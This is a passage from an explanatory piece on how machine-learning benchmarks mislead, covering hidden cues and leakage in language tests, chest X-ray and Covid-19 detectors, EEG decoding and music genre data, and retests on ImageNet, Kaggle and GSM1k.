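The third test concerns arguments. Each item has a claim, a reason, and two possible warrants, which are the unstated assumptions that connect a reason to a claim. In one item the claim is "Google is not a harmful monopoly" and the reason is "People can choose not to use Google". The system has to choose between "Other search engines don't redirect to Google", which supports the claim, and "All other search engines redirect to Google", which undermines it.

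In a 2018 contest on this test, only one system scored above 60%, where guessing would score 50%. Niven and Kao, two researchers at National Cheng Kung University in Taiwan, then trained BERT on it 20 times for *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments* (2019). The best run scored 77%, three points below people without training in the task. The median was 71%, and five runs failed to learn much. Niven and Kao did not believe that BERT understood the arguments. The Google item requires some knowledge of search engines, redirects and monopolies, and they saw no reason why BERT would have it.

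They hid the claim and the reason and trained BERT on the warrants alone. Its best run scored 71%. The most useful single word was "not", and the paper measures such cues in two ways. A cue's coverage, *ξ*, is the share of items in which the word appears in just one of the two warrants. Its productivity, *π*, is the share of those items in which that warrant is the right one. For "not", coverage was 64% and productivity 61% across the whole dataset. A system that follows the cue wherever it applies and guesses elsewhere would score

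*ξπ* + (1 − *ξ*)/2 = 0.64 × 0.61 + 0.36/2 ≈ 0.57.

On the test items alone, where the productivity of "not" was only 52%, a rule that looked only for that word would score less than 52%. BERT must have combined many clues, although people often retell this case as though it had simply searched for "not". That word alone could not have produced a score of 71%, let alone 77%, and on the items BERT found easiest, it relied less on "not" than the simpler models did.

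Niven and Kao account for the last six points by adding two small gains. The best run improved by about four points when BERT's input also included the reason, and by two when it included the claim instead. This is the weakest step of their argument, because gains from separate experiments need not add up and these come from the best runs. The median scores fell when the extra text was included.

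Their second experiment is more convincing. They added a copy of each item with the claim reversed. When the claim becomes "Google is a harmful monopoly", the right warrant becomes "all other search engines redirect to Google". Every warrant is now right once and wrong once, so a model that uses only the warrants can't score above 50%. BERT, trained on the original items, averaged 50% on the balanced test, and its best run reached 53%.

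Niven and Kao conclude that BERT had "learned nothing about argument comprehension", which seems fair for the version trained on the original items. But when they also trained BERT on reversed items, it scored above chance, which they attribute to other cues that link claims and warrants.

The makers of the test nearly found the flaw themselves. *The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task* (2017) describes an experiment in which they added reversed items to the training set, and their neural networks then did no better than guessing. They took this as a sign that nobody could solve the task just by looking at words and phrases. Niven and Kao's results suggest instead that the reversed items had removed the cues and left the networks nothing to use. The commission that watched Hans tap back Schillings's numbers had likewise run nearly the right experiment and explained the result away.

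### Who ran the check

A student, Leonid Keselman, found the SNLI flaw first, in a 2016 project. In materials for a Stanford course he taught on language understanding, Christopher Potts, one of SNLI's makers, credits the project with the observation that the hypothesis alone is enough to score far above chance, and writes that the three groups of 2018 "(re-)discovered" it (Potts, 2020). Poliak and colleagues acknowledge the project in a footnote as an independent discovery.

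The later finders also had ties to the benchmarks. Samuel Bowman, who had led the work on SNLI, was a co-author of *Annotation Artifacts*, as were Roy Schwartz and Noah Smith, who had been on the team that won the Story Cloze contest. Niven and Kao had worked on the argument test the year before. Most of them had something to lose by showing that the tests were easier than they looked, or at least had no rival to embarrass.

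They also needed little equipment. The PASCAL team had to extend an explanation method to a new kind of classifier before it could see the tag, but a partial-input baseline needs only the public data and an ordinary classifier, not access to the winning system. Potts's classroom version takes less than five minutes to run and scores 65.3% on SNLI's development set.

For the Story Cloze winner and for BERT on the argument test, the discovery delay was zero, because the same people published the record and its flaw together. For SNLI, the delay was about 31 months from its release to the first of the 2018 papers, or roughly a year if Keselman's project counts as public. The check would have been just as easy in 2015, but hardly anyone thought of running it. After one prominent success, researchers knew to try the same thing on the next test. Poliak and colleagues say that the Story Cloze work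 inspired theirs, and Niven and Kao cite Poliak's paper as a precedent for hiding everything but the warrants.

The idea has spread well beyond these three. *Natural Language Inference*, Potts's slides for the same course, lists similar flaws in tests of fact-checking, reading comprehension and answering questions about images.

### Choices without questions in 2025 and 2026

Many current benchmarks are multiple-choice, so they can be checked by hiding the question and showing only the choices. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) reports that a model shown neither the image nor the question scored 51% on MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of questions about images. With ten choices per item, guessing would score 10%. The paper also cites a score of up to 70% without the question on HellaSwag, an older test of choosing the most likely ending for a scenario.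 It suggests that benchmark makers' increasing use of language models to write the wrong choices may be a new source of cues.

These results are weaker evidence about today's winners than the SNLI results were about the systems of 2018. Those systems had trained on SNLI's own training set, including its clues. A general language model usually answers a benchmark without special training on it, so it may never have learned that benchmark's patterns. When the researchers had not trained it to answer from the choices alone, Qwen3-4B, a small open model, scored only 23% that way on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. They add that a model that can exploit the choices doesn't necessarily do so when it also has the question.

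Researchers can test for this by changing the question instead of removing it. *AI's understanding and reasoning skills can't be assessed by current tests*, by Ananya, describes an early example from 2021. Researchers took items from the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to, and altered them until the items made no sense. The language model RoBERTa, which had in some cases scored above 80% on the original test, still gave the expected answer at least 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It was evidently using associations between words, such as "roof" and "repair".

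*A System 1 Decision Model for Medical Multiple-Choice Questions* (2026) includes a tidier version of this control. It pairs each question with the choices from a different question and checks whether the model still picks the choice that was correct for the original question. A model that needs the question should fall to chance. The paper also gives a question-blind baseline, which always picks whichever choice was most often correct in training. This baseline scores 28%, so a model would gain very little from exploiting that particular habit of the test's writers.

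Other recent studies hide the choices instead of the question. *From Small to Large* (2026) gave twelve language models 2,576 medical questions with and without the choices, and accuracy was 31.3 percentage points lower without them. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) found smaller gaps on questions about the news, 11.0 points for Gemini 3 Pro and 21.3 for the much weaker GPT-4o mini. These tests are not partial-input baselines, and a drop in accuracy doesn't prove that the choices contained an unintended cue. Recognising an answer is easier than producing one, people can guess among choices too, and a grader may reject a correct answer that is worded unexpectedly.

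On this evidence, the answer choices help leading models less than weaker ones. The medical study compared a larger and a smaller model from each of six companies. The larger model led by an average of 10.1 points with the choices and 13.4 without them, and the gap was wider without them in all six pairs.

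## Cues that only a specialist recognises: X-rays, brain recordings and music

Any reader of English can see why "nobody" and "sleeping" gave away answers in SNLI once somebody has counted the words. Other cues are just as visible, but people understand them only if they know how the data was produced. For example, a programmer may not notice a thin tube across a chest X-ray, while a radiologist knows that a doctor put it there to treat the disease the system is supposed to find.

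The right check for an X-ray system depends on whether the cue exists outside the dataset or comes from how people collected the data. Hospitals everywhere treat collapsed lungs with tubes, so a system that looks for tubes may also do well at another hospital. A system that recognises one hospital's equipment should do worse there.

### The tube in the chest

ChestX-ray14, a US National Institutes of Health (NIH) collection, contains 112,120 chest X-rays of 30,805 patients. Software assigned each image up to 14 disease labels based on the radiologists' written reports. In *CheXNet*, Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues (November 2017) presented a neural network trained on this collection. It beat the best published results on all 14 diseases and, by their account, detected pneumonia better than practising radiologists. Two days later, Kubota (2017) announced the result on Stanford's medical news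 site in *Algorithm better at diagnosing pneumonia than radiologists*.

To compare CheXNet with people, the team had four Stanford radiologists label 420 of the pictures. They used the F1 score, which combines recall with precision, the share of positive answers that are right. They had no independent answer key, so they scored each radiologist against the other three and CheXNet, and CheXNet against all four radiologists. CheXNet scored 0.435 and the radiologists averaged 0.387, although one of them reached 0.442.

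Luke Oakden-Rayner, a radiologist in Adelaide, published a critique of the dataset on his blog on 18 December 2017, 34 days after the CheXNet paper. When he looked at the images, many labels seemed wrong to him, and many images labelled "pneumothorax" (a collapsed lung, with air trapped between the lung and the chest wall) showed a chest drain. A drain is the usual treatment, so these patients already had a diagnosis. His later paper, *Exploring large scale public medical image datasets* (2019), describes an inspection of about 700 images from two public collections.

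The CheXNet paper itself included an X-ray of a pneumothorax patient with a chest drain. One of the team's radiologists wrote the caption, which mentions the "chest tube" and credits the network with detecting the abnormal lung. So the team had the expertise to recognise the tube, but the paper doesn't discuss whether the network was using it.

Oakden-Rayner raised a suspicion in a blog post, and the measurements followed in September 2019, 22 months after CheXNet, in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019). The paper used a public reproduction of CheXNet. When Oakden-Rayner reviewed the model's mistakes, he noticed that the pneumothorax cases it missed often showed no drain. He then labelled every pneumothorax image in the test set by whether it showed a drain, and 80% did.

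The team measured performance by AUC, the probability that a system gives a randomly chosen picture with the disease a higher score than a randomly chosen one without it. Guessing gives 0.5. The network's AUC for pneumothorax was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without. The weighted average of the last two is 0.91, so the team probably didn't calculate all three figures from exactly the same pictures. A pneumothorax is usually harmless once treated but can kill if untreated, so the network did worse on the patients who most needed a diagnosis.

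This gap alone doesn't prove that the network relied on drains, because the untreated cases might be harder to see. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) provides better evidence. In two datasets, networks gave higher scores for pneumothorax when a drain was visible, even among patients without a pneumothorax.

Software can help with the search. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues grouped the pneumothorax X-rays by the network's internal description of them, then compared a group with many errors to a group with few. Drains appeared in 17% of the high-error group and 84% of the low-error group. But somebody still has to look at the two groups and recognise a drain. The same procedure also found no useful division in a collection of bone and joint X-rays. Auditors of medical systems more often divide the test results by facts in the patients' records. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification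 via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that this can't reveal a problem nobody recorded.

Researchers were still working around the labels in November 2026. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites Oakden-Rayner's findings as a reason to repeat its main result on a second collection, where a radiologist had outlined each pneumothorax by hand.

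### Recognising the hospital

In July 2018, eight months after CheXNet, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues reported a different cue in *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*. They gathered 158,323 chest X-rays from the NIH, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained neural networks of CheXNet's design to detect pneumonia, then tested them on new X-rays from the same hospitals and from others.

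Pneumonia was far more common in the X-rays from Mount Sinai (34.2%) than in those from the NIH (1.2%) or Indiana (1.0%). Most of the Mount Sinai patients were too ill to travel to the radiology department, and the software that labelled their X-rays also counted cases in which the radiologist had only mentioned pneumonia as a possibility. Where an X-ray came from was therefore a strong clue to its label.

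A separate network, trained only to name the hospital, correctly identified 99.95% of the NIH X-rays and 99.98% of those from Mount Sinai. Technicians place a small metal marker in the picture to show left and right, and its style varies between hospitals, but the network could identify the hospital without it. When the team divided each NIH X-ray into 49 squares, an average of 36 were each enough to identify the NIH with at least 95% confidence. Differences in equipment, processing or image compression could all have left traces.

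To see how much the hospital alone is worth, take a rule that ignores the picture and ranks every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient. Let *a* be the share of pneumonia pictures that come from Mount Sinai and *b* the share of the other pictures that come from the NIH. The rule ranks a pair correctly when the pneumonia picture is from Mount Sinai and the other is from the NIH, and it has to guess when both are from the same place. Its AUC is

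*ab* + ½[*a*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *a*)*b*] = (*a* + *b*)/2.

Applying each hospital's pneumonia rate to its share of the test pictures gives *a* ≈ 0.92 and *b* ≈ 0.80, so the AUC should be about 0.86. Zech and colleagues measured 0.861. A rule that uses no information from the lungs did better than their networks trained and tested at a single hospital.

They also built artificial training sets in which they controlled the pneumonia rate at each hospital.

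| Training pictures | AUC on new pictures from the same source | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.931 | 0.815 |
| Both, with pneumonia in 5% of each | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| Both, with 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The last two rows are the most persuasive because they differ only in their pneumonia rates. When the rates were equal, the network did about as well in Indiana as at the hospitals that supplied its training data. When they were very unequal, its score rose at those hospitals and fell in Indiana, as expected if it had learned to recognise the hospital.

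The network trained on both full collections had an AUC of 0.931 on the combined pictures, but this was misleading, since it scored only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai pictures alone and 0.733 on the NIH pictures alone. It also had the highest AUC in Indiana, so combining the hospitals may have both improved the network and inflated its score. Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, however, so all the figures from there are uncertain. In three of five comparisons, networks did clearly worse away from the hospitals they were trained on. The exceptions were the two single-hospital networks tested in Indiana.

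The problem also exists within one hospital. A network could tell X-rays from Mount Sinai's inpatient wards from those taken in its emergency department, with no errors in 6,254 images. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%). The team had to look at the X-rays afterwards to discover how the network told the departments apart. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's X-rays were stored with black and white reversed.

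### Covid-19 detectors

In early 2020, developers of Covid-19 detectors had few X-rays of infected patients. Many took them from a public collection of pictures cropped from scientific papers and websites, then used ChestX-ray14 for patients without the disease. Every systematic difference between the two collections therefore predicted the diagnosis. In April 2020 Gianluca Maguolo and Loris Nanni tested a partial-input baseline for such X-rays. They blacked out the centre of each picture, removing most of the lungs, and found that classifiers trained on what remained did about as well as those trained on the whole images.

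DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, then examined what the detectors relied on. According to Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, Alex DeGrave and Joseph Janizek were medical students taking doctorates in computer science. Developers had mostly published instructions for building their detectors rather than the detectors themselves, so the pair rebuilt a typical one and varied it, making hundreds of versions.

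The rebuilt detectors did well on new pictures from their own two collections but lost half of their performance on pictures from Valencia in Spain. DeGrave and colleagues checked some innocent explanations for the drop. Simpler networks showed the same drop, as did detectors tested only on Covid-19 patients in whom a radiologist had seen signs of the disease. The second result ruled out the explanation that the Valencia patients' lungs merely looked too healthy.

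Attribution maps often highlighted the left-right markers, as well as the lungs. To test whether the detector relied on the markers, the team swapped them between a positive and a negative picture. The detector's log-odds of Covid-19 rose by 13.85 for the negative picture, making the odds about a million times higher. For the positive picture, the log-odds fell by 5.63, which divided the odds by nearly 300. Swapping patches of the same size elsewhere in the pictures usually had much less effect. As with the copyright tag on the PASCAL horses, the swap is better evidence than the maps, though the figures are for one pair of pictures.

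They also warn against relying on a test at another hospital. Patients' shoulders tended to sit higher in the positive X-rays than in the negative ones, both in the original collections and in Valencia. A detector can use that difference, so some of the performance that remained in Valencia may also have come from such cues.

Medical knowledge seems to help when people assemble a dataset. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* checked four Covid-19 collections for cues such as sharpness and contrast. The one made by computer scientists had both, while the three curated by medical professionals had neither. However, one of those three supplied the positive images from Valencia that DeGrave and colleagues had paired with negatives from a single hospital in the same region, expecting few cues. Detectors trained on that pairing also did well on images from the same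 dataset and badly on images from elsewhere.

### Brain recordings that kept time

Electroencephalography (EEG) records small voltages from the scalp. At a leading computer-vision conference in 2017, Concetto Spampinato and colleagues presented a network that used half a second of EEG to tell which of 40 kinds of object a person was looking at. It was right 82.9% of the time, compared with 2.5% for guessing. The best earlier result they cited was 29% accuracy on 12 kinds of object.

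Six people each looked at 50 pictures of every kind of object. A participant saw all 50 pictures of pandas in a row, for half a second each, then a blank screen for ten seconds, then 50 pictures of something else. The team put 80% of the brain recordings in the training set and split the rest between tuning and test sets. Every test recording therefore came from the same 25 seconds as dozens of training recordings with the same label.

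EEG specialists know that the signal drifts, partly because of slow changes in the skin, so recordings made close together resemble each other whatever the person is seeing. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Beware of Overestimated Decoding Performance Arising from Temporal Autocorrelations in Electroencephalogram Signals*, express the consequence as a formula. If a recording *x* contains no information about the picture, a network can still work out the class *y* from the block *z*:

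*p*(*y* | *x*) = Σ *p*(*y* | *z*) *p*(*z* | *x*), summed over the blocks.

In Spampinato's design each block had only one class, so *p*(*y* | *z*) is 1 for that class and 0 for the others, and recognising the block is the same as recognising the class.

The flaw became public in December 2018, about a year and a half after the conference. Li, Johansen and colleagues (2018), in *Training on the test set?*, a group at Purdue University that included Jeffrey Siskind, reanalysed the published recordings and made new ones. Their main findings were these:

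- **A single instant was enough.** The original type of network scored 93.7% on the published recordings. When the group gave it only one millisecond from each, chosen at random, it still scored 92.9%. A brain's response to a picture unfolds over time, so the network can't have needed to follow it.
- **Random order removed the effect.** The group showed one person the same 2,000 pictures twice, once in blocks and once mixed. A standard classifier scored 100% on the blocks and 2.7% on the mixed pictures.
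- **False labels worked.** They then took the mixed recordings and gave everything in a block the same invented label. Accuracy was nearly perfect, although the labels had nothing to do with the pictures.

Spampinato's team had reported filtering out slow changes, which would have removed much of the drift, but they told the Purdue group by email that this was a misprint. When the group applied such a filter to the published data, the original network's score fell from about 93% to about 32%.

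The original team, Palazzo, Spampinato and colleagues, accepted part of this criticism in *Correct block-design experiments mitigate temporal correlation bias in EEG classification* (2020). They agreed that slow drift had inflated the 83% accuracy, and reported about 50% with proper filtering and a range of newer networks. They rejected the rest, and resented a title that suggested they had trained on the test set. They argued that their participants had rested after sessions of about four minutes, while Purdue's volunteer had sat through more than 23 minutes, long enough to get bored and for drift to swamp any response to the pictures.

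Their best argument concerns the blank screens. If the network had recognised only the drift, it should have matched the blank screen after the pandas to the pandas or to the next class. It did so only slightly more often than chance, and the result was similar when they repeated the test with mixed pictures and false labels. Drift may therefore have been weaker in their recordings than in Purdue's.

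But the 50% still came from training and test recordings in the same blocks. Filtering removes slow changes but not everything that distinguishes one half-minute from another, and the Purdue group could still predict false labels well above chance after filtering. With the correct labels, Palazzo and colleagues did no better than chance on their own mixed recordings. They attribute this to weaker brain responses when pictures change rapidly from one kind to another. That could be true, but then they would need other evidence that the high score reflects what people saw.

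*Object classification from randomized EEG trials* (Ahmed, Wilbur and colleagues, 2020), also from Siskind's group, reports a much larger experiment that found a small real signal. One man viewed 40,000 pictures in random order, which took more than sixty hours. The best of five classifiers scored 5.1%, about twice chance, while the type of network behind the original result scored 2.2%.

To get recordings with no brain activity, Xu and colleagues then put electrode caps on ten watermelons, recorded each for over an hour, and labelled the recordings as if the melons had been looking at Spampinato's 40 kinds of object. A simple network identified the "object" 88.8% of the time. It scored 69.8% on recordings of people who had been listening to speech, labelled in the same way. The watermelon results don't establish how much drift there was in the 2017 recordings, but they do show that a score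 of 83% under this design is no evidence that a network can tell from brain activity what someone is looking at.

Xu and colleagues conclude that researchers should never divide a continuous recording with a single label between training and test sets, but people still do. *Autoregressive Visual Decoding from EEG Signals* (2026) includes an additional test on EEG-ImageNet, a 2024 dataset in which participants saw 50 pictures of one category in a row. Following the dataset's original protocol, the networks are trained on the first 30 pictures and tested on the last 20. One of the older networks in the comparison scored between 9.7% and 29.7%, depending on the participant, where chance across the 80 categories is 1.25%. Testing on the last pictures puts more time between them and most of the training pictures, which may weaken the cue. But each test recording still comes from the same block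 as its training examples, so the scores don't show how much the networks learned from the pictures.

### Music below the range of hearing

The best-known benchmark for recognising musical genres went unexamined for a decade, perhaps because the task seems to require no special training. George Tzanetakis and Perry Cook introduced the dataset, now called GTZAN, in 2002. It has 100 thirty-second excerpts for each of ten genres and came without a list of artists or titles.

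Bob Sturm, a researcher in music and signal processing, identified most of the excerpts in the dataset and published a catalogue of its faults in 2012. Some excerpts were exact copies of others, some had the wrong genre label, some were distorted, and often several came from the same artist. A random split can put copies of an excerpt, or different excerpts by one artist, in both the training and test sets. A system can then score well by remembering the excerpt or by recognising a voice or the sound of a studio. Sturm found little sign in the literature that users of the dataset knew about these faults, and the dataset is still in use.

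Sturm also devised a test for the systems, which he compared to the experiments on Clever Hans. The tester alters a recording in a way that doesn't change its genre, such as by slightly adjusting the equaliser, and checks whether the system's answer changes. By choosing such adjustments, Sturm could raise the scores of leading systems to nearly perfect or lower them to about chance. This shows that a system depends on something other than genre, but not what it depends on. A system could also fail because an adjustment that listeners barely notice produces sounds unlike any in the training set.

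In a 2016 study, Francisco Rodríguez-Algarra, Sturm and Hugo Maruri-Aguilar identified one of the cues used by a type of system with some of the best published results on GTZAN. They traced which measurements the system used, altered the corresponding frequencies in the recordings, and found that it relied partly on sound below 20 hertz. People can't hear sound that low, so finding the cue required someone who knew how the system turned sound into numbers.

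### Similar molecules, and a count across the sciences

Leakage can be equally hard to see in chemistry. Drug designers want to predict how tightly a small molecule will bind to a protein. Many systems are trained on a database called PDBbind and tested on a standard benchmark called CASF. In 2025 David Graber and colleagues compared the three-dimensional structures in the two and found that nearly half of the test cases closely resembled something in the training data. A search for duplicates could miss these cases because the proteins and molecules can have different names. When the team removed the similar structures and retrained leading systems, the systems' scores dropped substantially. Graber and colleagues had a reason to look because they had a competing system, which held up better.

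A single MRI examination produces many nearly identical slices, so splitting images at random can put slices from the same patient in both the training and test sets. According to *More slices, less truth*, studies that split images this way usually report over 95% accuracy, while studies that keep patients separate report 60% to 90%. Rajpurkar and colleagues avoided this mistake with CheXNet by keeping each patient's X-rays in the same set.

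Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, collected such findings in a 2023 survey, which listed 17 fields where researchers had discovered leakage, affecting 294 papers. By 2024 their online list had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields. They also rechecked studies that had predicted civil wars with complex machine-learning models. Once they corrected the errors, those models did no better than logistic regression, a much older and simpler statistical method.

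Most of the entries come from specialists who reviewed work in their own field. The totals therefore depend on which fields specialists have checked, and we can't use them to estimate what share of all papers is affected. A field may be missing because its researchers split their data carefully, or because nobody has checked.

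## What happens when winners are tested again: new data and hostile opponents

Somebody found a flaw in each of the cases so far, so they don't show how common hidden flaws are. To estimate that, researchers have to retest many winners without singling out the suspicious ones. Several teams have done this, and the results depend on how much the new test differs from the old one. Most winners kept roughly the same rank on new items made in the same way, though their scores often fell. A superhuman Go program lost nearly every game against an opponent trained specifically to beat it.

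### Rebuilding two famous image tests

A public test set can become less reliable as researchers reuse it. They keep the changes that raise their test score, and some of those changes help only by luck on those particular pictures. This is called adaptive overfitting. To illustrate how large the effect could be, if 1,000 models all had a true accuracy of 80% and made independent errors, chance would move each score on a test of 10,000 pictures by about √(0.8 × 0.2 / 10,000) = 0.4 percentage points, and the best model would score about 81.3%. On a test of 100 pictures, the best would score about 92%.

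By 2019, researchers had been competing for almost ten years on ImageNet and on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes such as frogs and trucks. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set for each to check whether years of reuse had made the original test sets less reliable. They drew 2,000 new CIFAR-10 pictures from the larger collection that had supplied the originals. For ImageNet, they took 10,000 Flickr pictures uploaded in about the same period as the originals and gave Amazon Mechanical Turk workers much the same instructions as for the original set. They then ran dozens of published models on both the old and new test sets.

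Every model did worse, by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. But the order hardly changed.

| ImageNet model | Old test | New test | Old place | New place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |
| Fisher vector classifier | 35.1% | 24.1% | 65 | 65 |

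Three things could lower a score on a new test:

- chance in the choice of new pictures, which for 10,000 of them amounts to about one point either way
- adaptive overfitting to the old pictures
- a systematic difference between the old and new pictures, despite the effort to match them

The drops are too large for chance to explain. Later models lost less than earlier ones. If adaptive overfitting were the main cause, they should have lost the most, since their builders had more years of old test scores to learn from. Each extra point on the old test went with 1.1 extra points on the new one for ImageNet and 1.7 for CIFAR-10. Recht and colleagues therefore attribute the drops to the third cause, although they can't exclude a form of overfitting that lowers every model's score by about the same amount.

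They offer a simple model of how a slightly harder test could lower all the scores and keep the order. Give each classifier a skill *s*, and let the difficulty of the pictures follow a bell curve with mean *μ* and variance *σ*². If a classifier gets a picture of difficulty *τ* right with probability Φ(*s* − *τ*), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, then its accuracy on the whole test is

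Φ((*s* − *μ*) / √(*σ*² + 1)).

Raising *μ* lowers the number inside the outer brackets by the same amount for every classifier. A reduction of 0.33 turns the old scores of PNASNet, AlexNet and the Fisher vector classifier into 73%, 43% and 24%, each within about a point of the actual result. The team presents this only as an illustration.

It is less clear why the new pictures were harder. The team recorded what share of the workers picked each picture as an example of its class. A version of the new test made of the most popular pictures raised the average score by 2.1 points over the old test, while the version that best matched the old test lowered it by 11.8. Both versions used correctly labeled pictures from the same Flickr pool, so a seemingly minor decision about which pictures to keep moved the scores by 14 points, about the gap between the best and worst networks that came after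 AlexNet. Yet workers had picked the pictures in the matched version slightly more often than those in the old test (73% against 71%), so by this measure it should have been no harder. The matching may have been rough, because as few as ten workers judged a picture.

### Public and private scores on Kaggle

Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning contests, allows a cleaner test of adaptive overfitting. Contestants receive the test items without labels and submit answers to all of them. Kaggle secretly divides the items into a public part and a private part. The leaderboard shows only the public score during the contest, and the private score decides the winner. Where the division is random, neither part is harder than the other, so a gap between the two scores points to overfitting or chance.

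Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, compared the two scores in 120 contests, each with at least 1,000 submissions. They found little or no overfitting in most contests. The best submissions showed some signs of it, but the effect was typically less than one percentage point of accuracy. All four researchers behind the ImageNet retest also worked on this study, so the two studies are not fully independent.

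Most of the exceptions had an obvious cause. One contest had only 400 public items and 100 private ones. In another, contestants had to decode brain recordings from seven people. The organisers had divided the recordings by person, so a method could do well on the people in the public set and badly on those in the private set. That is closer to the hospital problem with chest X-rays than to overfitting to a test through repeated use.

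People sometimes overfit the public score on purpose. In a 2014 contest to detect signs of the Higgs boson, Luboš Motl's team led the public leaderboard but came eighth in the final ranking. According to *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020), the team said it had adjusted its settings semi-automatically to raise the public score. The winner's lead was solid, though. *MLE-bench* (2024), a benchmark that enters AI agents in old Kaggle contests, ranks the agents by private scores because its makers also found some overfitting to the public ones. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025), a review of 15 years of the site's data, plots several contests with large gaps between the two scores. Some of these contests were chosen because they had the largest average gaps, so the plots show that the problem still occurs but not that it is common.

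### School arithmetic, written again

Language models raise a different worry, because their training data may contain the test. GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, had been online since OpenAI published it in 2021. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) describes a new version, GSM1k. The data company Scale AI spent about $180,000 paying people to write and check it. The writers saw three GSM8K problems at a time and wrote new ones needing a similar number of steps, without help from any language model. Other people solved each problem independently, and the team discarded it if the answers differed. Of 2,108 problems, 1,205 remained after the checks and a final selection to make the answers similar in size to GSM8K's.

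The new problems closely resembled the old ones. People who saw four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, volunteers solved an average of 4.1 old problems or 4.4 new ones. Two models trained on data from before GSM8K appeared did about equally well on both sets, though they solved very few problems.

| Model | GSM8K | GSM1k | Change in points |
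|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7% | 35.7% | −8.0 |
| Math-Shepherd | 82.6% | 75.4% | −7.2 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 75.2% | 69.0% | −6.2 |
| GPT-4o | 93.1% | 92.9% | −0.2 |
| Mistral Large | 85.3% | 85.4% | +0.1 |
| GPT-4 | 91.1% | 92.3% | +1.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2% | 82.4% | +2.2 |

The largest drop was eight points. (Discover Magazine gave the figure as 13%, quoting an earlier version of the paper.) The scores of the leading models of mid-2024 barely dropped, and even the worst-affected models could solve many problems that were new to them.

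The team tested for memorisation by measuring how readily each model would generate the text of the GSM8K test. Models more likely to generate it tended to have larger drops, but the rank correlation was only 0.36, where 1 would be a perfect match. Math-Shepherd, one of the models that dropped most, was not especially likely to reproduce the test. Zhang and colleagues suspect that its training exposed it to the reasoning steps rather than the questions. Developers can also inflate a score by training on very similar problems, or by releasing whichever version of a model does best on the test.

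The leading models might have kept their scores because their builders kept the test out of the training data, or because a strong model learns arithmetic even if the test is in that data. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model whose score didn't drop, and the company seems unlikely to have cleaned the data for just one model.

The size of the drop also depends on the prompt. With different worked examples and a different answer format, the drop for Llama 3 8B Instruct shrank from 6.2 points to 2.3, while the drop for one version of Gemini 1.5 Pro grew from 0.5 points to 3.5. A gap of two or three points for a single model is therefore weak evidence either way, and the pattern across model families is stronger evidence.

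### The case for trusting the order

Hardt, who worked on the Kaggle study, argues that a benchmark can rank systems reliably even when its scores are inaccurate. Researchers mostly use benchmarks to choose which method to build on, so only the order matters. If a test is unusually easy, or contains a cue that helps every method about equally, all the scores are too high but the best method still comes first.

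There is strong evidence from image recognition that models keep their ranking on new data. The order of popular models on CIFAR-10 largely agrees with their order on ImageNet, and models that do better on ImageNet generally do better on other image collections too. Researchers also built a dataset called ImageNot from noisy web data, making it similar to ImageNet in size but as different as possible in every other way. The main network designs of the ImageNet years, trained from scratch on ImageNot, ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. The SNLI systems also kept their order on the items where clues in the hypothesis pointed to the wrong answer.

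But the ImageNot result applies to designs rather than trained systems, because each network was trained from scratch on the new data and could learn any cues in it. The result shows which design learns best from a given dataset, which helps researchers choose a design. It doesn't show what a particular trained system has learned, which a hospital needs to know before buying one.

The argument also depends on competitors using the cue to a similar degree, and they don't always. Zech and colleagues trained one chest X-ray network on data in which pneumonia rates differed greatly between hospitals, and another on data in which the rates were equal. The first network did better at the hospitals that had supplied the training data but worse in Indiana. The researchers created the difference in rates deliberately, so the result shows that a cue can reverse a ranking, but not how often this happens.

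Hardt accepts that the argument is weaker for language models. Nobody outside a company knows how much its model was trained for a test, and a worse model may score higher because it "crammed better". In GSM1k, for example, Math-Shepherd led Claude 3 Opus by 2.4 points on the old problems but trailed it by 7 on the new ones. With the other prompt, Opus led by one point on the old problems and nine on the new. Hardt proposes giving every model the same practice material before testing it. This would make the comparison fairer, but the models would also learn any cues in that material.

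Rankings that combine many tasks have another weakness, since adding a weak model can change the order at the top. Hardt defends rankings, but not every current leaderboard. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) introduces him as someone who thinks today's benchmarks are "fundamentally broken" but fixable.

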